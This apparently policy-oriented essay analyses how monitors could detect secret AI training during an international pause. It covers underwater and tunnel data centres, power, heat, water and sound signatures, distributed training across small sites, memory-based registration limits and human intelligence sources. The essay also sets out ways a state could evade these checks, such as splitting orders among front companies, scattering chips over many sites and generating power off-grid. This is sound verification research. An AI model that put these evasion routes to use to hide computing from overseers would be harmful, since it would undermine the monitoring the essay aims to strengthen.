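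The main difficulty with hiding a large data centre underwater is maintenance. While Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Software can handle some of these, but others need a technician to replug a connector or clean the end of an optical fibre. The servers in Natick, Microsoft's experimental undersea data centre, failed at about an eighth of the rate of servers on land, which Microsoft attributed partly to the dry nitrogen in the capsule. Teague and colleagues point out that nitrogen doesn't prevent the optical faults and that crews couldn't fix anything until they raised the whole capsule. A state could install large numbers of spare chips and links instead, but this would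 take a lot of money and time.

A finished underwater site would be hard to find. Teague and colleagues calculate how fast the water has to flow past the capsules to keep the warming too small to notice:

$$v = \frac{P}{c \times \Delta T \times w \times h}$$

Here *P* is the heat output, *c* the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of seawater by one degree, *ΔT* the largest temperature rise that natural variation would hide, *w* the width of the cluster and *h* the depth of water that mixes. For 200 MW, a rise of 0.3 °C, a width of 100 metres and a depth of 10 metres, *v* is 0.17 metres a second, and coastal currents are usually faster. Underwater microphones might pick up the transformers' hum, but only within about 5 to 20 kilometres, an area mostly inside the suspected state's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms hum at the same frequency.

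Monitors would do better to look for an undersea data centre before it reaches the seabed. The capsules are pressure vessels, and Teague and colleagues assume that only 20 to 30 shipyards could make them, since only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines. Around 60 ships can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the heavy power cables a large cluster needs. Commercial ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot those that switch their transmitters off. A monitor could track 30 ships and 30 yards individually, which nobody could do with every factory on land. This approach would miss cables laid before the agreement or mistaken for a wind farm's, and it would work less well if many ordinary factories learned to make the capsules. Even then, repair vessels would probably keep returning to the same patch of sea, which could reveal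 the site.

Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheat is more likely to build on land than underwater. Technicians can walk into a mine to make repairs, and the builders can pass off the excavation as mining or civil engineering. An ordinary industrial building is easier still, because equipment and staff arrive without attracting attention. Teague and colleagues calculate the chance of detecting underwater sites but not land sites, so this part of their ranking is a judgement, though a convincing one, since the worst problem of the underwater site hardly exists on land. They add that land sites may be easier to detect after construction.

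### What satellites can tell about a tunnel

Optical satellites photograph the entrances, roads, rock piles and support buildings. An analyst can measure a rock pile in successive images to estimate the largest volume the crew could have dug. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and comparing two radar images of the same place can reveal ground movements of a few millimetres. Such comparisons can show a growing pile or the ground sinking over a shallow tunnel. But radar doesn't penetrate rock to any useful depth, and a modern boring machine may hardly disturb the surface. Engineers in Dubai told Gulf News that their machine, which is 30 to 35 metres down, causes very little vibration.

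Neither kind of image shows what a tunnel is for. The same entrance and volume of rock could belong to an ammunition store, a command post or a data centre, and most suspicious tunnels would have nothing to do with AI. The supplies going in from outside are more informative. An ammunition store needs power for lighting and some ventilation, whereas 40,000 H100e need at least 60 MW. If a crew builds a large substation and a cooling-water pipe at a tunnel that isn't for a mine or a railway, a monitor has good reason to ask what the power is for.

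### Fordow

The closest precedent is Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, built inside a mountain near Qom. Commercial satellite images that the IAEA later acquired show construction there from 2002 to 2004, and again from 2006. Papers from Iran's nuclear archive, which Israeli agents took from Tehran in 2018, suggest that Iran first intended to make weapons-grade uranium in the tunnels. But at the time, the images showed only digging on a military base.

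CIA director Leon Panetta told Time magazine in October 2009 that Western intelligence services had noticed the site by 2006. One clue was an anti-aircraft battery that Iran moved there, which suggested that the site was valuable but didn't show what it was for. American officials said in September 2009 that they had watched the site for several years and that, early in its construction, it could have had several uses. They weren't confident that it was an enrichment plant until 2009, after the American, British and French services had combined evidence from several sources. They didn't publicly identify most of those sources.

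On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. Western officials believed Iran had learned the plant had been discovered. Four days later Barack Obama, Nicolas Sarkozy and Gordon Brown announced the discovery at the G20 summit in Pittsburgh. IAEA inspectors arrived on 26 October and found a plant with room for about 3,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Workers had put in pipes and electrical cabinets but no centrifuges. Enrichment began around the end of 2011.

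The monitors thus needed about three years to get from a suspicious tunnel to a confident accusation, and they still had two years left before the plant ran. They had that much time because the digging was slow. If a data centre were built in a converted factory, a three-year investigation would end long after the training run did. But Fordow was harder to spot in one respect, because it needed far less power and cooling than a dangerous data centre would. Three thousand of the centrifuges Iran was using then would have drawn less than 1 MW.

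Fordow also exposed a weakness in the rules. Iran claimed that it only had to declare a plant 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. The IAEA held that Iran had to submit the design as soon as it decided to build. A pause would have the same weakness if states had to declare a data centre only when the chips arrived, because a state could finish the building first and call it something else. If states had to declare any large new computing site at the design stage, monitors could treat undeclared construction itself as a violation.

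### Following the heavy equipment

Satellite analysts need a short list of places to examine, and equipment makers' order books could provide one. This table gives rough quantities for a single site, assuming typical sizes for each item.

| Equipment | Typical size | 40,000 H100e (60 MW) | 100,000 H100e (150 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | 100 MW | 1 and a spare | 2 and a spare |
| Diesel generators | 3 MW | 20 | 50 |
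| Chillers | 5 MW of heat | 12 | 30 |

Large transformers are the most useful equipment to track because they are built to order, can weigh more than 100 tonnes, and travel on special trailers or by rail. Generators are a less reliable sign. A project on a steady grid could do without backup power, since an outage would erase only the work done since the last saved copy of the model. An off-grid project would need far more generators, or turbines like those in Memphis.

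Any one of these purchases has many innocent explanations, but the combination is less common. Suppose 3,000 sites in a country have received a large enough transformer in the past five years, and 5 percent of them have also bought enough chillers for 50 MW. If 120 of those 150 sites are declared data centres, analysts have a manageable 30 left to examine closely. As with materials for a fab, a state could defeat this search by splitting its orders among front companies or diverting surplus equipment from a legal site. Foreign firms' records would also omit most of what a Chinese project bought, because China makes its own transformers, generators and chillers.

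Factory-built data centres change which suppliers matter to inspectors. Armada, an American company, makes modules that contain power, cooling and computing equipment, and customers can install them wherever there is electricity. It says they arrive in months and reduce construction noise and disruption, which would also leave less for satellites to photograph. But inspectors could watch the factories. Armada (2026) announced in November that production had started in Dublin, with a first order of five modules totalling just over 9 MW, enough to power about 6,000 H100e. A cluster of 40,000 H100e would take 34 of the company's 1.77 MW modules, or six of the 10 MW modules it launched recently, and the company would know where it had sent them.

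### Buried computing with a lawful purpose

Some legitimate customers now want their computers underground. On 23 September 2026 Traysar, a defence start-up that makes tunnelling machines, launched a truck-mounted boring platform called Terminus and announced a partnership with Armada. Simplify's *Traysar*, a company profile that reprints the firms' announcement and a 1 October report on the plan by the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, quotes Traysar's chief executive promising computing that is "concealed, hardened, and ready to operate when surface infrastructure cannot". The stated purpose is to protect military computing from missiles and drones. Armada says it has already supplied an army with a module after attacks on data centres in the Middle East.

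The plan is at an early stage. The two firms only "intend to explore" underground systems, and Traysar hasn't published how wide or how deep its machine can dig. According to Simplify, Traysar had not named any US government contract by November. One or two buried modules would be far too small for a dangerous training run on their own. Monitors would struggle to tell a cheat from an army protecting its computers from attack, because both would choose a closed site, bury the equipment, supply their own power and keep outsiders away. China has also been investing in underground military facilities, as a US government report to Congress noted in 2023, so neither side could assume that the other's tunnels were innocent or treat them all as violations.

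Large data centres on closed military land are also becoming normal. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* describes companies that will finance, build and run data centres on the Army's unused land. In November 2026 the Army offered land at nine more bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers on Military Bases* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the Army's condition that it won't consider proposals without a power plant. Once several bases have these data centres, a Chinese analyst who sees a picture of a new power station and rows of cooling units on an American base will learn very little from it. The analyst would need to know whether the site was on the register, and the Army would have to agree to list its own computers there.

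## Spotting a hidden data centre once it runs

A data centre that nobody noticed during construction still has to run for weeks or years. While it runs, it uses electricity and gives off heat, and its operators can't stop either without stopping the training. Monitors can calculate from the number of chips how much electricity and heat to look for.

### Heat, power and water

Nearly all the electricity a cluster draws becomes heat that it has to get rid of. Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s draw 150 MW, of which about 70 MW goes to the chips themselves and the rest to the network and other parts of the servers. In *How to Catch a GPU*, which examines how well monitoring works as sites get smaller, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) allow only 1 kW per H100, or 100 MW in all. An intermediate figure of 1.3 kW per chip gives 130 MW.

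Suppose water carries all this heat away and leaves the site 10 °C warmer than it entered. The flow it takes is:

$$Q = \frac{P}{c \times \Delta T}$$

*P* is the heat output, *c* is the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of water by one degree (4.2 megajoules) and *ΔT* is the rise in temperature. For 130 MW, *Q* is about 3 cubic metres a second, the flow of a small river. Cooling towers need far less water because they remove heat by evaporation, which absorbs about 2.4 gigajoules per cubic metre. They would evaporate about 4,700 cubic metres a day, as much as 31,000 people use at 150 litres each.

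More efficient chips make these signals weaker. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google data centre in Nebraska has 199,000 H100e with 237 MW of electrical power for computing, and projects 904,000 H100e with 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Power per H100e would fall from 1.19 to 0.44 kW, or by a factor of about 1.65 a year. The table applies those averages to a cluster of 100,000 H100e.

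| Year | Power | Water flow, warmed by 10 °C | Evaporation instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 119 MW | 2.8 m³ a second | 4,300 m³ a day |
| 2027 | 72 MW | 1.7 m³ a second | 2,600 m³ a day |
| 2028 | 44 MW | 1.0 m³ a second | 1,600 m³ a day |
| 2030, if the trend continued | 16 MW | 0.4 m³ a second | 580 m³ a day |

Only a project that can get new chips benefits from gains in chip efficiency. A stockpile of H100s will give off as much heat in 2030 as it does today, which is another reason for monitors to watch the fabs. Better algorithms help even a project with old chips, because it needs fewer chips for the same training run. If algorithms improve at a third of their historical pace, then after five years a project would need 6,300 H100e instead of 40,000 to match the yardstick run in a year, and about 8 MW instead of 52 MW.

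### Meters, power lines and cooling equipment

A data centre draws almost as much power at three in the morning as at midday, unlike most shops and offices. If utilities share their records, monitors can list every customer with a large, steady load and cross off the declared data centres. Smelters, chip fabs, paper mills, chemical plants, big hospitals and cryptocurrency mines would remain on the list. The cryptocurrency mines are the hardest to rule out. Monitors can check a smelter by the metal it ships, but a mine is full of computers and ships nothing, so somebody would have to look inside. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or an average of 75 MW each, which is enough for 58,000 H100s.

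A state that wants to hide a data centre may not share its utilities' records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests getting grid data through espionage or using devices to measure activity on the grid. As a precedent, it cites economists who compared China's energy use with its reported growth and suspected that the growth figures were too high. Such a comparison works for a whole economy but would miss a hidden 130 MW cluster, which would use only about 0.01 percent of China's average electricity output.

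Analysts can search satellite images for the equipment that powers and cools a data centre. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, they can pick out a substation's transformers, rows of backup generators and the large round fans of cooling towers with pixels of 50 centimetres, but generally need pixels smaller than 30 centimetres to see the fans on air-cooled chillers. A big building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. These are rules of thumb, since some data centres take power through underground cables, and in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates the substation may be indoors. The guide also concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW.

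Cooling equipment is the best clue to a site's size. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from the type of cooling and the number of units and fans. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that massive chillers are hard to hide and reveal capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". But analysts have to find the site first. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that some data centres will be too obscure to turn up in news, rumours or databases, and that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch has located sites with about 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. Epoch was looking only for large sites it could verify from public sources, so a government that searched everywhere should find more.

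Koopmanschap and Barten also report one measured test of an automatic search. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program that classifies satellite images of buildings. It found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four of the smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The sample was very small, and as far as anyone knows, none of the owners was hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they base their limit of 10,000 H100e for reliable detection on this single study, though they also give a physical reason for it.

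| Site | Power | Cooling equipment outside | What else looks like this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Few buildings of the same size |
| 1,000 H100e | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | About 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | Millions of ordinary businesses |

A cluster of 10,000 H100e fits into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks unusual. A cluster of 1,000 H100e would not stand out in this way. The size at which a cluster stands out depends on its power use, though, and at the efficiency Epoch projects for Omaha in 2028, a 10 MW site could run about 23,000 H100e.

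False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than the test suggests. Suppose a country has 500,000 large industrial buildings and a classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand. Analysts would have to investigate 500 false alarms to find perhaps one hidden data centre. If meter readings showed that only 5 percent of those 500 sites had a steady load above 10 MW, the list would shrink to 25. Neither overhead images nor meter readings are much good alone, but they fail for different reasons, so a site that looks ordinary from above may still use a suspicious amount of power.

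### Power made on site

A project can keep its load off the grid by generating its own electricity, but then it needs fuel. At an efficiency of 40 percent, producing 130 MW takes 325 MW of fuel. That is about 780,000 litres of diesel, or 26 large road tankers, every day of the training run. A gas plant would need about 780,000 cubic metres a day through a pipeline. The rest of the fuel's energy becomes heat at the generators, so the whole site releases about two and a half times as much heat as the computers do.

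Analysts can count the exhaust stacks of gas turbines, which look round from above. Exhaust gases are harder to trace to a building. The European satellite instrument TROPOMI measures nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant from burning fuel, in pixels of about 3.5 by 5.5 kilometres. A new plume in empty country might lead a monitor to a remote mine, but emissions from one small plant near a city would blend into those from traffic and factories.

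Wasil and colleagues warn that a project could put its data centre inside a power station, where fuel deliveries, exhaust and large transformers would look normal. Monitors could check by comparing the fuel a station burns with the electricity it sends to the grid. A station always uses some of its own output to run equipment such as pumps and fans, but a hidden 130 MW load would take an extra 13 percent of a 1,000 MW plant's output, which would be hard to attribute to that equipment. The comparison requires accurate figures for both fuel and exports. It would be harder at a hydroelectric dam, where inspectors would have to calculate the energy input from the flow of water.

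On-site generation may also become too common to be suspicious, even outside army bases. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that policies encouraging companies to bring their own power to new data centres could make off-grid computing normal.

### Looking for the heat itself

Thermal cameras on satellites measure how warm surfaces are. Wasil and colleagues call them particularly promising, because computers produce a lot of heat and it is difficult to mask. That is true of the total, but most of the heat leaves in moving air, water or vapour, and a camera mainly sees the surfaces of the cooling equipment. If warm equipment covers an area *a* of a pixel with area *A*, it raises the pixel's average temperature by roughly:

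$$\Delta T_{\text{pixel}} = \Delta T_{\text{equipment}} \times \frac{a}{A}$$

Landsat 8, a US civilian satellite, has thermal pixels 100 metres wide. If the cooling equipment for a 130 MW site covers 2,000 square metres, is 10 °C warmer than its surroundings and falls within one pixel, it raises that pixel's average temperature by 2 °C, which analysts might notice on a cold night. The equipment for a 1.3 MW site would cover about 20 square metres and raise the average by 0.02 °C, which they would certainly miss. The commercial satellite HotSat-2 has pixels 3.5 metres wide and works by day or night. The smaller site's equipment would fill more than one of those pixels and could show up as a warm spot, but so could a bakery, a laundry or a heated greenhouse.

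A single thermal image of an unknown building is therefore weak evidence, but a series can be useful. If an abandoned factory is cold all winter and then stays warm every night for three months, somebody has started using it. Thermal images can also show whether a suspicious site is running, which ordinary photographs often can't. *Verification for International AI Governance* and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) both cover satellite monitoring, and the second recommends using infrared and ordinary images together with inspections of suspect sites. Cloud can block the view for days, so monitors need repeated passes.

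Warm water is easier to recognise than warm air if there is enough of it. Researchers once tracked the plume from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometres, but that plant generated about 5,900 MW of electricity and released even more as heat. Adding 130 MW of heat to a river that carries 100 cubic metres a second would warm it by only 0.3 °C once the water had mixed. A satellite would be more likely to detect the warming near the outfall or in a still lake. Teague and colleagues think it would probably miss even a large cluster on the seabed in most coastal waters.

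### Water records and sound

If a site uses evaporative cooling, its water use can reveal it. Cooling towers have to flush out the salts that evaporation leaves behind. If they flush out a quarter of the water they take in, a 130 MW site needs about 6,200 cubic metres a day. A utility would notice a new customer of that size in a small town, although paper mills and food factories can use as much. Operators could also pump from a river or a well, so monitors would want to see abstraction permits as well as water bills. A 1.3 MW site would need only about 62 cubic metres a day, which a hotel could plausibly use. Air-cooled sites use almost no water, so low use doesn't rule out a data centre.

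Sound is useful only at close range. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply. Teague and colleagues cite a level of 60 to 61 decibels for transformers of about the size that serves a thousand H100s. If *n* of them stand close together and each produces 61 decibels at one metre, the level at a distance of *r* metres is roughly:

$$L = 61 + 10 \log_{10} n - 20 \log_{10} r$$

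A hundred transformers would produce about 41 decibels at 100 metres and 21 at a kilometre, compared with around 30 in the countryside on a quiet night. Fans and generators are louder and would carry further. A sensitive microphone can pick a steady tone out of louder noise, but factories and electrical substations also hum. Koopmanschap and Barten regard sound, vibration and electromagnetic emissions as ways to confirm a suspicion, because somebody has to put sensors near the site first. Vibration sensors would be most useful above a suspected tunnel, which is hidden from cameras, although dampers under the machines could weaken the signal.

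### Network traffic and distributed training

Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, but if they are all in one data centre, this traffic never leaves the building. The site's traffic with the outside world is modest and irregular, and a secret project could do without most of it. Intercepting internet traffic would therefore reveal little about a single large site. A project that splits its chips among many sites has to send data between them during training, and monitors could look for that traffic.

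In ordinary training, each group of chips works on its own batch of examples. After every step, the groups combine their proposed changes to the weights so that they all continue with the same model. This requires a very fast network. Distributed training methods, such as the DiLoCo family that Google researchers introduced in 2023, let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then exchange compressed summaries of how their weights have changed, average the changes and continue training.

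In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish training across several clusters from decentralised training, in which members of a community contribute their own computers. They warn that both could make AI development harder to detect and shut down. A secret project would resemble training across several clusters, since one organisation would own or control all the sites.

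The largest published run with these methods produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion weights that participants trained together over the internet. The run took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about 0.1 percent of the yardstick run and just under half the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴. Participants compressed each update by a factor of 146. At four bytes per weight, a full update is about 290 gigabytes and would take more than six hours to send at 100 megabits a second, while the compressed version takes under three minutes. The chips spent 94.5 percent of their time computing, and the model matched Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023, with substantially less training data. This is good evidence that a fairly large model can be trained over slow connections, but much weaker evidence that a run a thousand times larger could be.

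Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a simulator to estimate how far these methods could go. He assumes that every site stays below the MIRI draft's registration limit of 16 H100e, has a 100-megabit connection and runs for about two years. His measure of the useful result is:

$$C_{\text{useful}} = C_{\text{raw}} \times \eta \times \chi$$

*C*<sub>raw</sub> is the total FLOP the chips perform. The factor *η* accounts for the work lost because the sites train separately. Compressing the updates loses about 1 percent, and going many steps between exchanges loses 2 to 10 percent. Most of the loss comes from averaging copies of the model that have diverged, which can waste 10 to 85 percent of the work. The factor *χ* is a penalty for training a model that is too small. Each site has little memory, so the project may have to train a small model on a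 huge amount of data, which improves it less than the same computation would improve a larger one.

| Computation after losses from working apart | Small sites | Hardware cost | Useful computation after both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

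The first row shows that a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would be hard to enforce, because two sites of 16 H100s would draw only about 21 kilowatts each, and no satellite or meter could pick them out. But the useful computation in the last column grows slowly. Between the last two rows it less than doubles, to about 4 percent of the yardstick run, while the cost rises almost ninefold. Rahman's adjusted figures therefore give weak support to his conclusion that distributed training could match current frontier models on hardware below every proposed limit. He argues that *χ* penalises moderately small models too heavily, since developers often prefer them because they are cheaper to run. But the model in the last row is more than moderately small for its training, which is 51 times the recommended amount for its size.

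The simulator's results at this scale are also uncertain. Rahman fitted its main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion weights, then extrapolated to hundreds of times more copies. He describes most of his extrapolations as pessimistic about performance, but says he favoured the cheat by assuming unlimited high-quality data and years of undisturbed operation. The finding that small sites can pass 10²⁴ FLOP looks reliable, but what they could do above 10²⁶ FLOP is unknown.

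Slow connections mainly raise the cost of training rather than prevent it. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, Rahman estimates hardware costs of $13 million with connections of 1 gigabit a second, $31 million at 100 megabits, $119 million at 30 megabits and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits. Latency hardly matters, because sending an update takes far longer than waiting for the first reply. Governments could in principle cap connection speeds, but 10 megabits is a small fraction of the average home download speed in China or the United States, and the public would not accept such a cap.

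Rahman considers internet traffic monitoring nearly useless for detecting distributed training, whether by states or private groups. Each small site needs less than 40 megabits a second, which is below the average upload speed of a US household, and encryption hides the contents. Monitors could look for years of regular exchanges among the same group of addresses, but backups and video services also produce steady traffic. He says more research is needed to tell whether a reliable method exists. Until then, traffic records would be more useful for tracing connections from a site that monitors have already found.

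### A hundred sites

A state with a large hoard could use sites bigger than 16 H100e. It could, for example, divide 100,000 H100s among 100 sites of 1,000 chips, with each site drawing 1.3 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that the world has between about 1,300 and 30,000 data centres of at least 1 MW. Satellites and electricity meters would not distinguish the 100 secret sites from these, or from the hospitals, cold stores and supermarkets with similar loads.

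This arrangement would slow the project somewhat. Rahman's model gives an efficiency *η* of 26 percent for a run on 101 of his small sites. Sites of 1,000 chips should be more efficient because they could hold larger models, which lose less when the sites average their results. Even at 26 percent, 100,000 H100s would do the work of 26,000 in one place, enough to match the yardstick run in about 18 months, so a monitor can't dismiss a project just because its hardware is scattered.

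A project split across 100 sites would need 100 buildings, power connections, internet lines and sets of cooling equipment, each of which leaves a contract or a delivery record. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 cluster, each site would have an interruption roughly every two days. Repair technicians would have to be within reach of every site, and any of them could reveal the project.

A hundred sites also give monitors a hundred chances to find one. If monitors have a 1 percent chance of finding each site in a year, they have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one, by the same formula as for random checks of a chip register. At 3 percent per site, the chance rises to 95 percent. These figures assume the chances are independent, but they wouldn't really be. If the project used the same supplier or company name everywhere, one careless invoice could expose all the sites, while good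 security at one site probably means good security at the others.

Finding one site wouldn't stop a project spread across several. Google researchers published a version of DiLoCo in 2026 that keeps training when some sites drop out. Rahman therefore recommends that inspectors coordinate their visits to suspected sites instead of visiting one at a time. They could search the first site's purchase records, payments and network connections for links to the rest, ideally before staff at the other sites learn of the discovery.

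This is partly why Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than look for data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis supports this preference. They expect that as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks, searches for hidden sites will fail before controls on chip production or on declared data centres do. They think even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out if somebody is deliberately hiding them.

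### A limit on memory

Distributed training has already led MIRI to change its draft treaty. The original rule counted chips at different sites as one cluster if the connections between their machines exceeded 25 gigabits a second in total. MIRI chose that speed because it is slower than the links AI developers normally use but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. The rule also covered chips that worked together over a slower network, so it already applied to small sites that trained one model together. But this was hard to prove, because if inspectors found one small cluster, its owner could say that it had nothing to do with any other.

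MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes a second limit, based on memory. Owners would have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its chips were slow. Some older AI chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster of them can have 4,000 gigabytes and still count as less than 16 H100e. Under the original rule, that cluster could legally hold a much larger model than 16 H100s can.

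Memory matters because each site has to hold a copy of the model and the working data for training it, which takes about 14 bytes per weight in Rahman's examples. He estimates that the new limit would cut the largest model an unregistered site could train from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. A project could settle for a smaller, lower-quality model or split a larger one between sites, which would be less efficient. Either way, it would need about five times as many sites to reach the same quality.

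MIRI's post says the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model, while Rahman's full paper puts the increase at roughly 50 percent for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. The post also says that a network would need tens of thousands of sites, but the largest network in the paper's main results has 4,706. The paper's figures are the better guide because the paper states its assumptions. A 50 percent increase wouldn't deter a government, but it might deter a company, and the extra sites would give monitors more to find.

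The new limit would place little burden on honest owners. A standard Nvidia server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, half the limit, and graphics machines for film work mostly use a different kind of memory that doesn't count. It would also simplify inspections, since inspectors could add up the memory of the chips in a room without proving what the owner was using them for. The new limit would hardly affect a state with 100 sites of 1,000 H100s each, because each site would already break the original limit.

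## Learning of a secret project from the people in it

A project spread over a hundred ordinary buildings might escape detection by satellites and electricity meters, but people would still have to design its training runs, replace its broken chips and guard its doors. Any of them could tell a monitor what a building is for, which satellite images and meter readings rarely show.

### Who would have to know

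Developers' lists of contributors give a rough idea of how many people it takes to make a frontier model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts the names on three of these lists.

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

The companies define contributors differently, and the lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. But a secret project has no customers, so it could skip much of the work that goes into a commercial product and might manage with 100 to 500 researchers and engineers. The other numbers in the next table are guesses for a single site with 100,000 H100s.

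| Group | Number | What they would know |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 100 to 500 | The purpose, the methods and the progress so far |
| Data-centre operators | 50 to 200 | How many chips there are and how hard they run |
| Builders and electricians | 500 to 3,000 | The location, layout and power supply |
| Suppliers and hauliers | 100 to 1,000 | Which equipment went where |
| Officials, guards and security officers | 100 to 500 | That there is a secret, and sometimes what it is |

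A secret project would involve roughly 1,000 to 5,000 people, of whom perhaps a few hundred would understand what it was doing. An electrician might know only that a warehouse has far more power than it should need, but that is still useful to a monitor who already has a satellite image of the site.

Researchers are the easiest group to watch because there are so few of them. The top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, though this is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Perhaps some hundreds of them are critical, but that is only a common belief. Scher and colleagues think that about a million people work for the relevant hardware companies. An intelligence service could track where 500 people work, and probably 5,000, but not a million.

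A list of today's leading researchers would become less useful with time. A state could train capable graduates unknown to foreign intelligence services, and ten years into a pause they would have a decade of experience. A monitor would therefore have to watch universities and research institutes too.

### How the information would get out

An intelligence service can recruit an agent who keeps working in the project, reports in secret, and can answer new questions for years. A defector can report only what he knew when he left, and his disappearance warns the project. Whistleblowers come forward on their own, to the monitors or to a journalist.

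*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that human sources will matter more as AI makes technical collection cheap and widely available, fills the world with disinformation and noise, and perhaps makes electronic communications less secure. But it also suggests that security services could use AI to predict where case officers, who recruit and run agents, will operate. The second claim is more persuasive because it goes against the interests of the CIA, which recruits agents and so has an interest in the first.

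Intercepted messages are most useful for showing who is in contact with whom, since encryption usually hides the contents. If forty AI engineers switch off their phones near the same industrial estate every morning, an intelligence service can become suspicious without reading their messages. Hackers might also get into the project's networks. The training cluster can stay off the internet, but its contractors still send invoices and somebody has to pay the staff, so hacking a small building firm's accounts might reveal more than attacking the cluster.

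National agencies would do most of this work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies, and that states would be reluctant to let an international body spy on them. Under an agreement between the United States and China, smaller countries could rely on each rival to watch the other, but would struggle to check the evidence.

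### When researchers fall silent

The people in a secret project can also give it away when they stop publishing. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, then an air force lieutenant, looked through foreign physics journals in a library in Voronezh. He had helped to discover the spontaneous fission of uranium two years earlier and wanted to see how others had responded. He found no responses, and he noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that their work had become secret and wrote to Stalin in April to urge a Soviet bomb programme.

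Flerov was right that American physicists were withholding papers on fission, a practice they had begun in 1940. But his letter was not Moscow's first warning. In autumn 1941, Soviet agents in London had already reported on British plans for a bomb. Flerov could infer from the missing papers that a secret programme probably existed, but the agents could also report what was in it.

The same inference would be harder to make about AI, because researchers change jobs often and companies already keep many of their methods secret. Suppose 2,000 researchers in a country publish regularly and 15 percent of them stop each year for ordinary reasons. If a secret project recruits 60 of them, the number who stop rises from 300 to about 360, an increase that a weak job market could also cause. But if 40 of the recruits are among the country's 100 specialists in distributed training, about half of those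 specialists would stop publishing that year, when a monitor would expect 15 to stop. Monitors should look at the narrow specialities that a secret project needs, and ask where the people who stopped publishing went.

Under the MIRI draft, honest researchers would also have to stop work on better training methods, so a researcher's failure to publish would be weak evidence of secret work. But under Plan A, nearly all research would be public, so a talented researcher who published nothing would stand out.

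### A model of leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a simple formula for the chance that a secret comes out through the people who keep it:

$$L = 1 - e^{-t\left(1-(1-p)^N\right)}$$

*N* is the number of people who know, *p* is the chance that any one of them exposes the secret in a year, deliberately or by accident, and *t* is the time in years. The chance that at least one person exposes it in a given year is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, which the formula treats as a constant yearly rate. When the chance is small, *L* is approximately *N* × *p* × *t*, so doubling either the staff or the duration doubles the risk.

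Grimes took *p* from three American scandals: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study that left Black men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. For each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out, then solved for *p*. PRISM gave the lowest value, 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about four in a million, and the FBI the highest, 2.45 × 10⁻⁴. For 5,000 people over three years, the lowest value gives:

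$$L = 1 - e^{-3 \times 0.0202} \approx 0.06$$

| People who know | Chance of exposure in 3 years, lowest *p* | Highest *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6 percent | 29 percent |
| 5,000 | 6 percent | 88 percent |
| 30,000 | 29 percent | 95 percent |

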